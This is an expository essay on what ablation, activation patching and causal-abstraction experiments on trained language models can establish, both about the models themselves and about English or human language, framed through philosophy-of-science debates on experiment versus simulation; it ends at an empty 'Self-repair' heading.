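# Experiments on Trained Neural Networks as Evidence About the Networks and About What They Represent

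## Trained networks, experiments and the systems they stand for

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at the next word or a label for the picture, through a long series of simple calculations. A procedure called training finds the numbers used in those calculations from examples. Researchers experiment on the trained network by deleting parts of it, overwriting its internal values or giving it test questions, and recording the output. They publish many of the results as findings about other networks, AI systems that nobody has built yet, the part of the world that the training data describe, or the human mind and brain. Each of these uses relies on an inference from the network to something else, and what could justify that inference differs from case to case.

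### Weights, activations and training

The smallest working part of a network is a unit. It receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The number that results is the unit's activation. Units stand in layers, and in the plainest kind of network each layer feeds the next, so that one line describes the whole step:

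new activations = f(W × old activations + b)

Here W is the table of weights between the two layers, b is a list of constants that training also sets, and f is the fixed function, which must be nonlinear (otherwise a stack of layers could do no more than a single one). After training, the weights stay the same while the activations change with each input. Changing a weight therefore affects the network's response to every later input, whereas changing an activation affects only the current run.

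A language model is a network that takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Most current ones are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each position. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this stream to a memory that the components read from and write to.

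Training begins with random weights and a loss, a formula that scores how bad the network's outputs are. For a language model, the usual loss is the average of −log p over all tokens in the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The value of −log p is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training program runs the network on a batch of text, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this process, called gradient descent, over a very large body of text, and then the developers fix the weights.

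No one writes a rule of grammar during training. A trained model might give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". Weights that do this lower the loss, because people mostly write such sentences correctly. But the loss does not specify how the network should arrive at the answer, and very different weights can reach nearly the same loss. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) similarly describes developers as designing the rules of training, from which specific behaviours emerge.

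Millière and Buckner argue that a network can be hard to understand even when every weight is open to inspection. An entire language model could be written out exactly as one enormous mathematical function, but the function would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a given context. Knowing the training objective or the architecture would not explain it either. People who want to know how a trained network works have to investigate it much as they would investigate an organism, with the great advantage that they can read and change every number in it.

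### Intervention, observation and control

*Are computer simulations experiments?* (Beisbart 2017) requires that an experimenter intervene on a system, observe that same system, and do both to learn how it reacts. A potter also pushes at clay and watches it, but she normally isn't experimenting, because she uses what she sees only to shape the pot. She would be experimenting if she wanted to learn about a new sort of clay.

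Researchers can often recover a fact from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, by training a small classifier on them, but this doesn't show that the network uses the fact. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. To find out whether the network uses the information, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the output changes too. This reasoning rests on an account of causation that Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher James Woodward, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all other variables stay fixed.

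An intervention also needs a control. Early researchers who disabled units at random found that a network's performance tends to decline gradually with damage, so a lower score after a deletion may only mean that the network has lost some of its parts. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) addresses this by running the model three times for each sentence and layer. One run leaves the model intact, another sets to zero the internal features suspected of signalling a broken grammatical rule, and the third sets to zero an equal number of other features chosen at random. If the targeted deletion has no more effect than the random one, the suspected features have no special role that the test can detect.

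### Object system and target system

Experimenters often intervene on one thing to learn about another. Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, recalls that Ernest Rutherford experimented on samples of gold and drew a conclusion about the structure of all atoms, including those in lead, hydrogen and phosphorus. The gold was his object system, the system he acted on and observed. Atoms in general were his target system, the system he wanted to learn about. The two can also be the same, as when an engineer deletes part of a network to learn how that network works.

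An experiment is internally valid if the intervention, and nothing else, produced the change observed in the object system. External validity concerns the inference from the object system to the target. Beisbart holds that this inference is not part of the experiment itself. This division is useful here because it allows for a faultless experiment followed by a bad inference. But a researcher who is wrong about what happened in the object system has no sound basis for an inference about the target.

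External validity typically fails when an effect depends on a factor that the experimenter held constant and that has a different value in the target. A drug trial on students misleads about the elderly if age alters the drug's effect, but if it doesn't, the trial can still give the right answer. Artificial conditions are therefore not an objection in themselves. The critic has to name a factor and give some reason to think it matters, and the experimenter has to give some reason to think it doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), establishing external validity takes "an argument of some substance" for both experiments and simulations.

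### How a trained network differs from a simulation

Since a network runs on a computer and can stand in for something else, it is easy to take it for a simulation. In the narrow sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a computer simulation is a program that works out, step by step, the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model of some real system. Beisbart's example is a cosmologist who assumes a nearly even distribution of matter in the early universe and has a computer follow its evolution, by equations, up to the formation of galaxies. When the result disagrees with the known universe, she concludes that one of her assumptions about the starting conditions was wrong. (Philosophers dispute whether she is also running an experiment.)

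A cosmologist who writes a simulation knows from the start what it is supposed to represent, and she can defend each part of it by pointing to a part of the real system. The same holds for models built without an established theory. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation consists of coloured squares on a chess board with preferences about their neighbours, and Schelling wrote those preferences himself. Nobody writes the corresponding rules into a language model. Training fits the model to text, and a low loss shows that its predictions match text of that kind, but not that anything inside the model corresponds to anything outside it.

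Some networks are built to model a specific target. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a small network and obtained errors like those of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain injury. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the networks of that period, which researchers engineered to model specific human targets, with the general-purpose language models damaged in its own study. A company may build a language model only to produce useful text for a chat service. One researcher may later treat the same weights as a record of written English, and another may treat them as a model of a reader's mind, though the company intended neither.

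In Roush's comparison of experiment and simulation, someone running a simulation has to model how the target works, and so has to make definite claims about its workings. Rutherford could experiment on gold without making such claims, because his sample belonged to the same kind as the rest of the world's gold, and members of a kind tend to share even properties that nobody has examined yet. Belonging to the same kind is what matters, rather than looking alike or sharing a material. Green jadeite looks more like green nephrite than like lavender jadeite, but lavender jadeite is the better guide to its specific gravity.

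A language model is not a specimen of a human speaker, and nobody has built the workings of human language into it. A researcher who experiments on one to learn about people therefore can't rely on either connection to justify her conclusions. If she wants to learn about other language models, her position is closer to Rutherford's in generalizing from a piece of gold foil to other gold, although language models may not be as uniform a kind as gold.

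### One deletion and five conclusions

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on seven language models that shows how widely the possible conclusions can differ. One of the models was Gemma-3-4B, a Google DeepMind model with 4.3 billion parameters (weights and constants). The experiment used BLiMP, a benchmark that covers 67 grammatical phenomena with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not, and a model gets the pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

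For each phenomenon, the researchers used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units whose activations differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In Gemma, which has 34 layers with 2,560 residual-stream values each, 1% is 870 units. They set these units to zero and tested the model on the other half of the pairs. Gemma's accuracy fell by an average of 20.91% across the phenomena.

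One could report this result as a fact about Gemma, about language models, about the text that people write, or about human language, or as a forecast about models that do not exist yet. One of these claims can be true when another is false. People might process all kinds of agreement in one place in the brain even if no language model did, and the result for Gemma would stand even if every other model behaved differently.

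All the evidence relevant to the claim about Gemma lies in Gemma itself. To check whether the loss of these particular units caused the drop, Kryvosheieva and colleagues deleted random sets of the same size. Across the seven models, the drop averaged 1.68% for the random sets and 7.61% for the targeted ones. They also tested on sentences that had not been used to choose the units, which guards against a selection that fits only the sentences used to make it. The targeted deletions still did more harm than random ones when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros. Whether a model with 870 silenced units resembles any state it enters in ordinary use is also a question about Gemma, and the choice among types of ablation matters to it.

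A general claim about language models needs evidence from more than one of them, and here the evidence is mixed. Mistral lost 12.72% under the same procedure, while the DeepSeek model lost only 0.76%, less than the seven models lost on average from random deletion. The remaining four lost between 3.92% and 5.54%. Deleting the units most tied to a grammatical phenomenon therefore damages grammatical judgement on average across the seven models, but the claim is doubtful for at least one of them. The seven are also models that companies happened to release, not a random sample. Roll and colleagues found more agreement when they damaged five models of about one billion parameters from three families and sorted the faulty output by symptom. The mix of symptoms was nearly the same across families, with similarity scores between 0.91 and 0.97, where 1 means identical proportions. These five models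 were similar in size, however, and the same researchers found that size matters.

Nobody can experiment on a model that does not exist yet, so a forecast needs either a trend that has held as models changed or a reason to expect training to keep producing the same arrangement. The seven models show no clear trend. The smallest, GPT2-XL, lost 4.13%, and the two largest, Mistral and DeepSeek, lie near opposite ends of the range. In Roll and colleagues' models of one billion parameters, damaging a single component in a single layer produced many symptoms. At seven billion parameters, removing one layer's component produced no symptoms that their test could detect, and the familiar contrast between attention and feed-forward parts returned only when they damaged several layers at once. A forecast of the effect of single-layer damage at seven billion, based on the results at one billion, would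 therefore have been wrong.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different types of agreement (subject with verb, determiner with noun, pronoun with antecedent) share between 15% and 23% of their most responsive units, against 6% to 8% for agreement and other phenomena. This doesn't establish that agreement is a single regularity in written English. A program generated the BLiMP sentences, which human speakers then checked, so the scores don't measure what people write. The overlap might also come from the transformer's design or from a tendency of gradient descent to reuse units. Supporting the claim about written English would require measuring text itself, or at least comparing the network with evidence obtained independently of it.

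The study does make one comparison of this second sort. Using linguists' databases of syntactic features for 57 languages, the researchers found that Gemma's agreement units overlapped more between languages with more similar syntax. This is better evidence about something outside the network than any deletion in English could be, but it is a correlation in one model, and it concerns how languages relate to each other rather than the make-up of English text.

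Evidence about human language has to include data from people. Kryvosheieva and colleagues have no such data, so they offer their result as a source of hypotheses, e.g., that some grammatical phenomena overlap more than others in the brain. Roll and colleagues used the same list of symptoms to score the output of damaged models and 6,000 samples from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech from people with aphasia (language impairment after brain damage) and from healthy controls. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' responses and 10.9% of the human samples, while unclear meaning appeared in 14.4% of the models' responses and 45.2% of the human samples. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language pathologists had annotated, 50 of 306 human samples fitted the template of a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of 255 model samples did. Some damaged models came closer to some types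 of aphasia than to others, but Roll and colleagues judge that the differences far outweigh the similarities. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the scoring in the main comparison, so the exact percentages depend on how it interpreted each symptom, but the broad contrast remained when they used a different model as the scorer.

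## Whether an intervention on a network is a real experiment

Philosophers have disputed for several decades whether a computer simulation is a kind of experiment, and the same doubt applies to work on trained networks. To test Gemma, Kryvosheieva and colleagues changed some numbers in a computer's memory and read off others. A sceptic could call this a long calculation and object that the word "experiment" gives it the authority of laboratory work. The philosophers had weather models and simulated galaxies in mind, so their arguments may only partly apply to trained networks.

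### The identity thesis and the dependence thesis

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the February 2026 revision of its entry on simulation, distinguishes two theses. The identity thesis is that computer simulations literally are experiments. The epistemological dependence thesis is that if simulations are experiments, this is a reason to believe the hypotheses they support. It is a good reason on the weak version, the best reason on the strong version, and the only reason on the strongest version. This second thesis rests on the idea that science justifies its beliefs chiefly through experiments, so a simulation can justify a belief only to the extent that it is an experiment.

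Norton and Suppe, writing about atmospheric models in 2001, argued for both. They required certain formal relations between the model, the physical system and the computer that runs the model. The encyclopedia's entry objects that real simulations rarely meet these conditions, because they idealize and approximate too much. A language model is even further from meeting them, because nobody designed its parts to represent anything.

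Applied to Gemma, the identity thesis is that deleting 870 of the model's units is literally an experiment. The dependence thesis is that the conclusions drawn from the deletion are credible because it is an experiment. Someone can accept the first thesis and reject the second.

### The machine as the object

In 2009 the philosopher Wendy Parker argued that a simulation study is an experiment on a physical thing, a programmed digital computer. The scientist changes the machine's state by setting the starting values and launching the program, then observes what the machine does. Parker added that no account of how simulations justify belief can ignore the machine, because hardware can fail and scientists have to adjust their simulations when computers change.

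Beisbart replies that the only systems an experimenter could be both acting on and observing in a simulation are the hardware and the target. The target is ruled out because the cosmologist neither acts on nor observes real galaxies. With the hardware, when she reads "1.2" on a print-out, she learns the surface temperature of a simulated star, but she usually has no idea which electrical states in the processor produced the figure. She may have sent the job to a network of computers and never found out which of them ran it. In that case she hasn't observed the hardware or knowingly intervened on it. Hardware failures matter only as failures of a tool, just as someone who looks up an old file may worry about a faulty disk without experimenting on it.

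In a footnote he extends the hardware argument to all computations, which include those of trained networks, and for these the argument seems right. Researchers who delete units from a language model write an instruction that names a layer and a position. They don't measure voltages and couldn't say which transistors the instruction affected.

But the object of the experiment could also be the network itself, rather than the hardware or the target. A cosmologist uses her program only to learn about galaxies, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues intervened on Gemma, recorded its accuracy and wanted to know, among other things, how Gemma reacts. If the network is the object, all of Beisbart's conditions appear to hold. He makes a similar concession about hardware, that when scientists run a program to check the accuracy of a machine's arithmetic, the run may count as an experiment on the machine.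 He doubts that it is also a simulation, though, because nobody performs it to learn about a simulated target.

Arnold's *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments* (2011) allows a similar exception. In his terms, a simulation run only to study the properties of the model has no target system in nature. According to the encyclopedia's entry, Herbert Simon anticipated in 1969 that a simulation could be both the instrument of an investigation and its subject. Beisbart's objection therefore does not apply when the question is about the network's own behaviour, provided that a network is something one can intervene on.

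### Chip, function or set of weights

Beisbart requires the object of an experiment to exist in space and time. Some philosophers describe simulations as experiments on mathematical models, but he takes this to be a metaphor, since he finds it hard to understand what it would literally mean to intervene on one.

A trained network can look like exactly such a thing. With its weights fixed, it is a function f that assigns an output to every input, and nobody can alter a function. Setting 870 units to zero gives a second function, f′, and leaves f as it was. On this reading the researchers evaluated two functions on the same pairs of sentences and subtracted one score from the other:

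drop in accuracy = accuracy(f) − accuracy(f′)

Nothing reacted to anything. The result would be a fact of arithmetic, though one that nobody could have found without a computer.

The set of weights is a better candidate for the object. A training run produces the weights at a particular time, a company stores them in a file, and researchers load a copy into a machine. That running copy is located in space and time. Each of its states causes the next, and a researcher can halt it partway through a sentence, overwrite an activation and let it continue. She knows what she is changing under the description that matters to her, "this unit in this layer", and her ignorance of the voltages is no more of an obstacle than a botanist's ignorance of the molecules in a leaf she removes. The relation between the running copy and the model instance resembles the one between a culture in a flask and a bacterial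 strain: the biologist works on the culture and reports on the strain. (Wendy Parker's "programmed digital computer" comes close to this object if the stress falls on "programmed". Arnold points out that her wording doesn't commit her to treating a simulation as a trial of the bare machine.)

Treating the weights as the object of the experiment affects which repetitions are worth doing. The weights do nothing without a program that applies them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that changing the computer, programming language or compiler can alter a simulation's results. Repeating a run with identical code on an identical machine therefore tests little. Arnold recommends moving a simulation to another software package or mathematical library to see whether the result holds. If a result doesn't hold after such a move, it is about a particular installation rather than about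 Gemma.

Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2009), in *Computer simulations as experiments*, argue that simulations yield information about the world because of their "semantic levels", that is, what their states and symbols mean, and not because they run on physical machines. For example, the mark "1.2" stands for a number, and the number stands for the temperature of a star.

The architecture of a trained network supplies only some of these meanings. The program fixes which unit each number in Gemma's twelfth layer belongs to, but we need an intervention to test the hypothesis that a unit's activation also signals a plural subject. So if Barberousse and colleagues are right that a simulation's authority comes from meaning, an experimenter on a language model starts with very little authority to draw conclusions about anything except the model.

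### Whether the result was merely calculated

The weights, the test sentences and the code together determine Gemma's accuracy after the deletion. A critic may conclude that the researchers only worked out a result that was already settled.

Determinism alone can't be the problem, because if the laws of physics are deterministic, they also settle the outcome of every laboratory experiment in advance. Beisbart therefore calls a result over-controlled only if the assumptions needed to set up the study logically imply it. The Michelson-Morley experiment, which tested whether the earth moves relative to a supposed ether, rested on many assumptions, but they didn't imply its outcome. Anyone simulating the experiment would have to build in, at least implicitly, an assumption about whether the earth moves relative to the ether, and the result would follow from that assumption. A simulation therefore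 can't by itself refute the assumptions on which it runs.

His treatment of fluids shows how to apply the test. A physicist may know the equations that govern a fluid but be unable to solve them, so she pours the fluid and watches. The equations and the starting conditions together imply what she will see, but she doesn't need the equations to run the experiment, so there is no over-control.

To delete units from Gemma, researchers have to assume that the file contains Gemma, that their selection procedure picked the intended units, and that their code sets those units to zero. These assumptions don't imply a fall of 20.91%. That result follows only when the values of 4.3 billion parameters are added. Whether the study is an experiment or a calculation depends on whether those values count as assumptions. The run needs them, but the physicist's experiment also needs the fluid itself, not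 a description of it. The analogy is imperfect because a file of weights is both the thing under study and a complete description of it, while a fluid comes with no such description. A strict reader could therefore count the file as a premise and call the whole study a calculation.

That verdict would do little to weaken the researchers' findings. Over-control is a problem in cosmology because the program's assumptions may be false of real galaxies. Gemma's weights are part of Gemma itself, so a correct calculation from them yields a truth about the model. The result can also refute what the researchers believed about the model, for instance by showing that the chosen units matter no more than random ones.

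Beisbart's thought experiment about a calculating genius supports the same point. He imagines a woman who does any calculation within milliseconds and makes the same sorts of errors as a computer. Scientists could give her the algorithm of a simulation and use her answers exactly as they use a computer's, although no one would have experimented on a computer or on the target. He infers that the value of a simulation doesn't come from its being an experiment, even if it is one. If she were given Gemma's weights, the test sentences and the list of 870 units, she would report the same fall in accuracy, apart from rounding, and her figure would be as good as the published one. The dependence thesis looks doubtful for networks too. The figure is credible because it is calculated from Gemma's own weights. Any person or machine that calculates Gemma's output from those weights produces that output,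 whereas calculating a galaxy's history doesn't produce a galaxy.

Roush gives a more general answer to the charge of mere calculation. Information can be present in a set of assumptions without anyone knowing it, just as whatever determines an experiment's outcome is already present in the sample. When Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at gold foil in 1909, nobody knew how positive charge was distributed inside the atom, but the foil deflected the particles anyway. Someone simulating the experiment with the same knowledge would have had to guess a distribution, and the result would have depended on that guess.

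Researchers who delete units from a language model are in the position of Geiger and Marsden, because they don't know how the units work together, but that organization still affects the score. They would be in the position of someone running a simulation if they built a simplified model of Gemma from a theory of how it handles agreement and then deleted parts of that model. An exact simulation of Gemma would be another copy of Gemma.

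Randomness does little to make a test on a network an experiment rather than a calculation. Chat services usually draw each next token at random, according to the probabilities that the model assigns, but Beisbart denies that random elements turn a simulation into an experiment, since scientists normally make sure that the fluctuations are too small to matter. The BLiMP test compares probabilities and requires no random draws. A test in which the model can act on outside computers or people would clearly be more than a calculation, because the weights do not determine how those computers or people respond.

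### Prior knowledge and new data

Arnold regards simulations as tools for working out the consequences of what scientists already know. Only experiments, he argues, generate new empirical data, operate directly on the target system (though not all do), and test fundamental hypotheses, meaning ones that known facts and laws neither imply nor rule out. Before Thomas Young demonstrated that light behaves as a wave, a simulation of his double-slit experiment would have been useless, because its outcome would have depended on whether the programmer had built in waves or particles. Simulations can still give us new knowledge. Arnold's example is a quantum-mechanical computation indicating that hydrogen atoms tunnelling through energy barriers contribute to the enrichment of molecular hydrogen in outer space. He does not count this result as new data, because it follows from the theory and the modelling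 assumptions.

Arnold's second difference favours the researcher who asks about the network itself, because she operates directly on the thing she wants to understand. The first is harder to apply. Arnold counts data as new only if previous knowledge doesn't imply them. Gemma's weights imply the result of the deletion, so anyone who has the weights could be said to have the result already. But an outsider who tests a company's private model through its website doesn't have the weights, and nothing she has implies the result. If having the weights decided whether the data were new, the same test on the same model would be empirical for her and theoretical for the company's staff.

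Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, objects to any criterion with this consequence, because a study's status shouldn't depend only on what a particular researcher knows. It makes more sense to ask what a researcher acts on and wants to find out, and by that standard both the outsider and the employee are experimenting on the model.

Arnold's warning does apply when the question concerns English. A language model learned whatever regularities of English it has from its training text. Deleting part of the network may reveal a regularity that linguists had missed, but it adds no observations of how people write, and training may have introduced patterns that the text doesn't contain. Arnold counts magnetic resonance imaging as measurement despite its heavy computation, because the image describes the same body that gave off the signals. Some researchers would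 like to use trained networks as measuring instruments in a comparable way.

### What the name "experiment" adds

Parke argues against an assumption that defenders and critics of the identity thesis often share, that a study's value depends on which label it deserves. Her main case is Richard Lenski's long-running work on evolution, which began in 1988 with twelve genetically identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in twelve identical flasks. By the usual standards this is plainly an experiment, but biologists have drawn very different conclusions from it.

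After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate had risen a hundredfold in three of the twelve populations. The explanation was that certain gene variants raise the mutation rate and spread because they happen to be in the same genome as beneficial mutations, and asexual reproduction keeps them together. The researchers suggested that the same mechanism could operate in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. That inference relies on the bacteria in the flasks and those in patients belonging to the same species or closely related ones.

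Lenski and colleagues also noticed that cell size grew in steps. In one population it held steady for 300 generations, rose by more than 25% over the next 100 and then levelled off again. They proposed that a similar process, in which rare beneficial mutations sweep through a population, might explain sudden changes in the fossil record. Kinship can't justify this comparison, because the fossils come from all sorts of organisms. The researchers instead stated two conditions under which it would hold: the population has used up its existing variation in fitness, and beneficial mutations are so rare that they occur one at a time. Both inferences rest on the same flasks, and the word "experiment" applies equally to both, so it doesn't help anyone judge either one.

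Conclusions from a deletion in Gemma divide in a similar way. An inference to another model with the same architecture and training recipe can be based on kinship, although the results for Mistral and DeepSeek show that kinship among language models can be weak. An inference to human readers needs something like the two conditions in the fossil case: a statement of the process that the network and the reader supposedly share, and evidence that both have it. Researchers who damage a model to learn about aphasia really do intervene on the model. With respect to the brain, they perform what Beisbart calls a quasi-intervention, a stand-in for an intervention that they don't make. He doesn't count a modelled experiment as an experiment, and on his account the stand-in works only if the model resembles the brain in the relevant respects.

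Surprise can't justify the wider inference either. Some philosophers hold that only experiments can truly surprise people, since programmers know what they put into a simulation. Parke's counterexample is Avida, a simulation in which small self-copying programs compete for computer resources. Its users wanted a population that couldn't adapt, so they ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed any that did better there. The population kept adapting because some programs had evolved to respond to the test environment's inputs by performing worse, so the test didn't catch them. The users learned something unexpected about Avida, but whether anything similar happens among living organisms was a separate question. Likewise, an unexpected result in a language model is first a discovery about that model.

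Parke thinks the difference between experiment and simulation matters. When scientists know little about a target, it is often best to start with a sample of it or a close physical approximation. Chemists, by contrast, know enough about bonding to compute the effect of swapping one atom for another in a familiar molecule. Language models are poorly understood and easy to obtain, which is a good reason to experiment on the models themselves. Calling such work an experiment commits researchers to using controls and repeating the work under changed conditions, and it allows a result to count against their beliefs about the model. Calling it an experiment doesn't settle what the damaged network reveals about the intact one, or whether the result holds for any other target.

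## What ablation and patching establish about the network

Deleting a component gives evidence about the network itself, but what the result shows about how the network works depends on which values replaced the component's own and on how the rest of the network responded. Either can change the component's measured importance severalfold.

### An ablation step by step

Nobody can simply take a component out of a running network, because the formula for the next layer still needs a number in its place. Every ablation is therefore a replacement. The experimenter picks a component Z (a unit, an attention head or a whole layer), a set of inputs and a score, usually the loss. She runs the intact network on each input and records the loss. Then she runs the same input again, overwrites Z with some value a, lets the later layers compute from there, and records the loss a second time. The effect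 of Z is the average difference:

effect of Z = average over inputs x of [loss on x with Z set to a − loss on x with the network intact]

If the intact network gives the right next word a probability of 0.5 and the damaged one gives it 0.2, the loss rises from about 0.7 to about 1.6, and the effect on that input is 0.9.

The loss can measure distance from the correct answer or from the intact network's answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the intact network's answer because the aim is to explain what the network does, including its mistakes. The choice can reverse a result, because deleting a component that pushes the network towards a common mistake brings the output closer to the correct answers but further from the network's normal behaviour. Averages can also mislead, since a component that helps on half of the inputs and does equal harm on the other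 half has zero average effect on the loss against the correct answers.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

The value a is most often zero, the component's average over a set of inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another input drawn at random (resample ablation). Li and Janson add optimal ablation, which uses the constant that reduces the network's performance least.

Suppose a unit takes the values 8, 10 and 12 on three equally common inputs, the network's output is this value, and the loss is the squared distance from the intact output. Mean ablation sets the unit to 10, so the losses are 4, 0 and 4, with an average of about 2.7. Zero ablation gives losses of 64, 100 and 144, with an average of about 102.7. All but 2.7 of that comes from moving the unit away from its usual level of 10. The remaining 2.7 comes from losing the differences between the inputs, which were the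 unit's only information about which input the network had received. Resample ablation gives an average of about 5.3, because the randomly drawn value can fall on the opposite side of the mean from the original value. The optimal constant in this case is the mean.

Real networks are not linear, so zero ablation can do a different kind of damage in them. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, 5 − h), where h is the value of the first unit. The later unit is 0 when h is 8, 10 or 12, and also when mean ablation sets h to 10, but zero ablation makes it 5. Zero ablation has then switched on a unit that was off for every ordinary input, and any effect that unit has on the output will be counted as part of the ablated unit's importance.

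Li and Janson call these two sources of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers compute as if the input had been different, or receive a combination of values that never arose in training. To measure deletion alone, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces a component's value with the constant that gives the lowest loss. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the current input can give a lower loss. A method that draws replacements at random averages the losses of many constants, so its loss can't be lower than that of the best constant. Zero, the mean and the optimal constant all remove everything the component carried about the current input, so Li and Janson attribute any loss beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

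Li and Janson measured this excess in GPT-2-small, an early language model from OpenAI, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from a replacement tailored to the task, the component's value on the same sentence with other names in it. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean, 0.828 for resample and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

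These figures come from one small model and one narrow task, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Optimal ablation measures how well the network could have done without the component, and it needs a separate optimization for every component. The constant it uses may also be a value that the component never takes in ordinary runs. Still, the figures make zero ablation hard to defend as a default. Zero ablation makes sense where a component's usual value is zero. According to Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, this is true of the features in a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-describes activations as a combination of many features, most of them zero at any moment).

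Mean ablation can put neurons in a state they never normally enter. In an example Mueller repeats, the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, and their average is the centre of the circle. Researchers also don't always mean the same thing by the term. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a procedure that "mean-ablates" attention heads by making each head attend equally to all the tokens so far. The head's output still varies with the input, because it is an average of what those tokens contain, whereas ordinary mean ablation fixes the output. Still, Kryvosheieva and colleagues were right to repeat their deletions with averages in place of zeros, because a fall in accuracy under zero ablation alone might have come mostly from spoofing.

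### Activation patching

An ablation disturbs everything that a component carries. To find what a component contributes to one fact, researchers take the replacement value from a carefully chosen second input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the output of one feed-forward block with that block's saved output from the Louvre run. If the score of "Paris" rises and the score of "Rome" falls, the block carries information about which landmark the sentence names. She repeats this for each block.

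The two prompts share their language, grammar and type of answer, so the patch leaves these unchanged. This is the method's main advantage, but it also limits what patching can show. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find the components that distinguish the two leaders. It will miss any component that makes the answer a country, because the answer is a country in both runs.

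Patching can run in two directions. In noising, the experimenter puts activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt and checks whether this breaks the behaviour. In denoising, she puts activations from the original prompt into a run on the altered one and checks whether this restores the behaviour. Noising tests whether the patched component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, given everything else in that run.

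Heimersheim and Nanda show that noising and denoising can give different answers about the same circuit. In an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present. The altered prompt consists of random words. Noising either word, the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising finds the whole circuit, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head alone isn't enough because "Peace" is still missing, but the neuron's restored value already reflects every earlier step.

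The opposite happens when two components can each do the job alone. Noising one of them changes nothing, because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. An experimenter who used only noising would conclude that neither component was involved.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching shows that a part of the network affects the output, but the description of what that part computes is usually the experimenter's interpretation. Causal abstraction tests that interpretation. The researcher writes a simple algorithm for the task and states which part of the network corresponds to each variable in the algorithm. She then patches the algorithm and the network in the same way, which is called an interchange intervention, and compares the results.

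*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a task with four shapes in two pairs. The answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair does, and answers True when they agree.

On the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm answers False. On the input square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair doesn't match. If the algorithm runs on the first input but takes the value of its first variable from the second input, neither variable indicates a match, so it answers True. If four particular neurons store the first variable, as claimed, then copying their values from the second input into a run on the first should also switch the network's answer from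 False to True.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of a first and second input. Geiger and colleagues set one network's weights by hand so that it would pass every test, and confirmed that it did.

Training is unlikely to produce anything so tidy. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the task, they could not tell from its weights whether it followed the algorithm. They used distributed alignment search, which holds the network fixed and trains a rotation of its activations, so that a variable in the algorithm can correspond to a weighted combination of many units. After the rotation, the algorithm described the trained network too.

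A component that merely affects the output would not pass this test reliably, since disrupting it would tend to produce errors rather than the specific answer the algorithm predicts for each swap. The accuracy still needs a baseline, because with only two possible answers, a network unrelated to the algorithm could agree with it about half the time.

Researchers also have to limit the search for a correspondence. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear mapping can align any algorithm with a network. A perfect score would then reflect the flexibility of the mapping. A rotation is much more restricted, and researchers can test it on swaps not used to train it. Even so, a high score shows only that the algorithm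 fits the network's responses to the swaps tested, and another algorithm might fit them equally well. Mueller points out that a low score doesn't indicate what is wrong with the proposed algorithm.

### Self-repair

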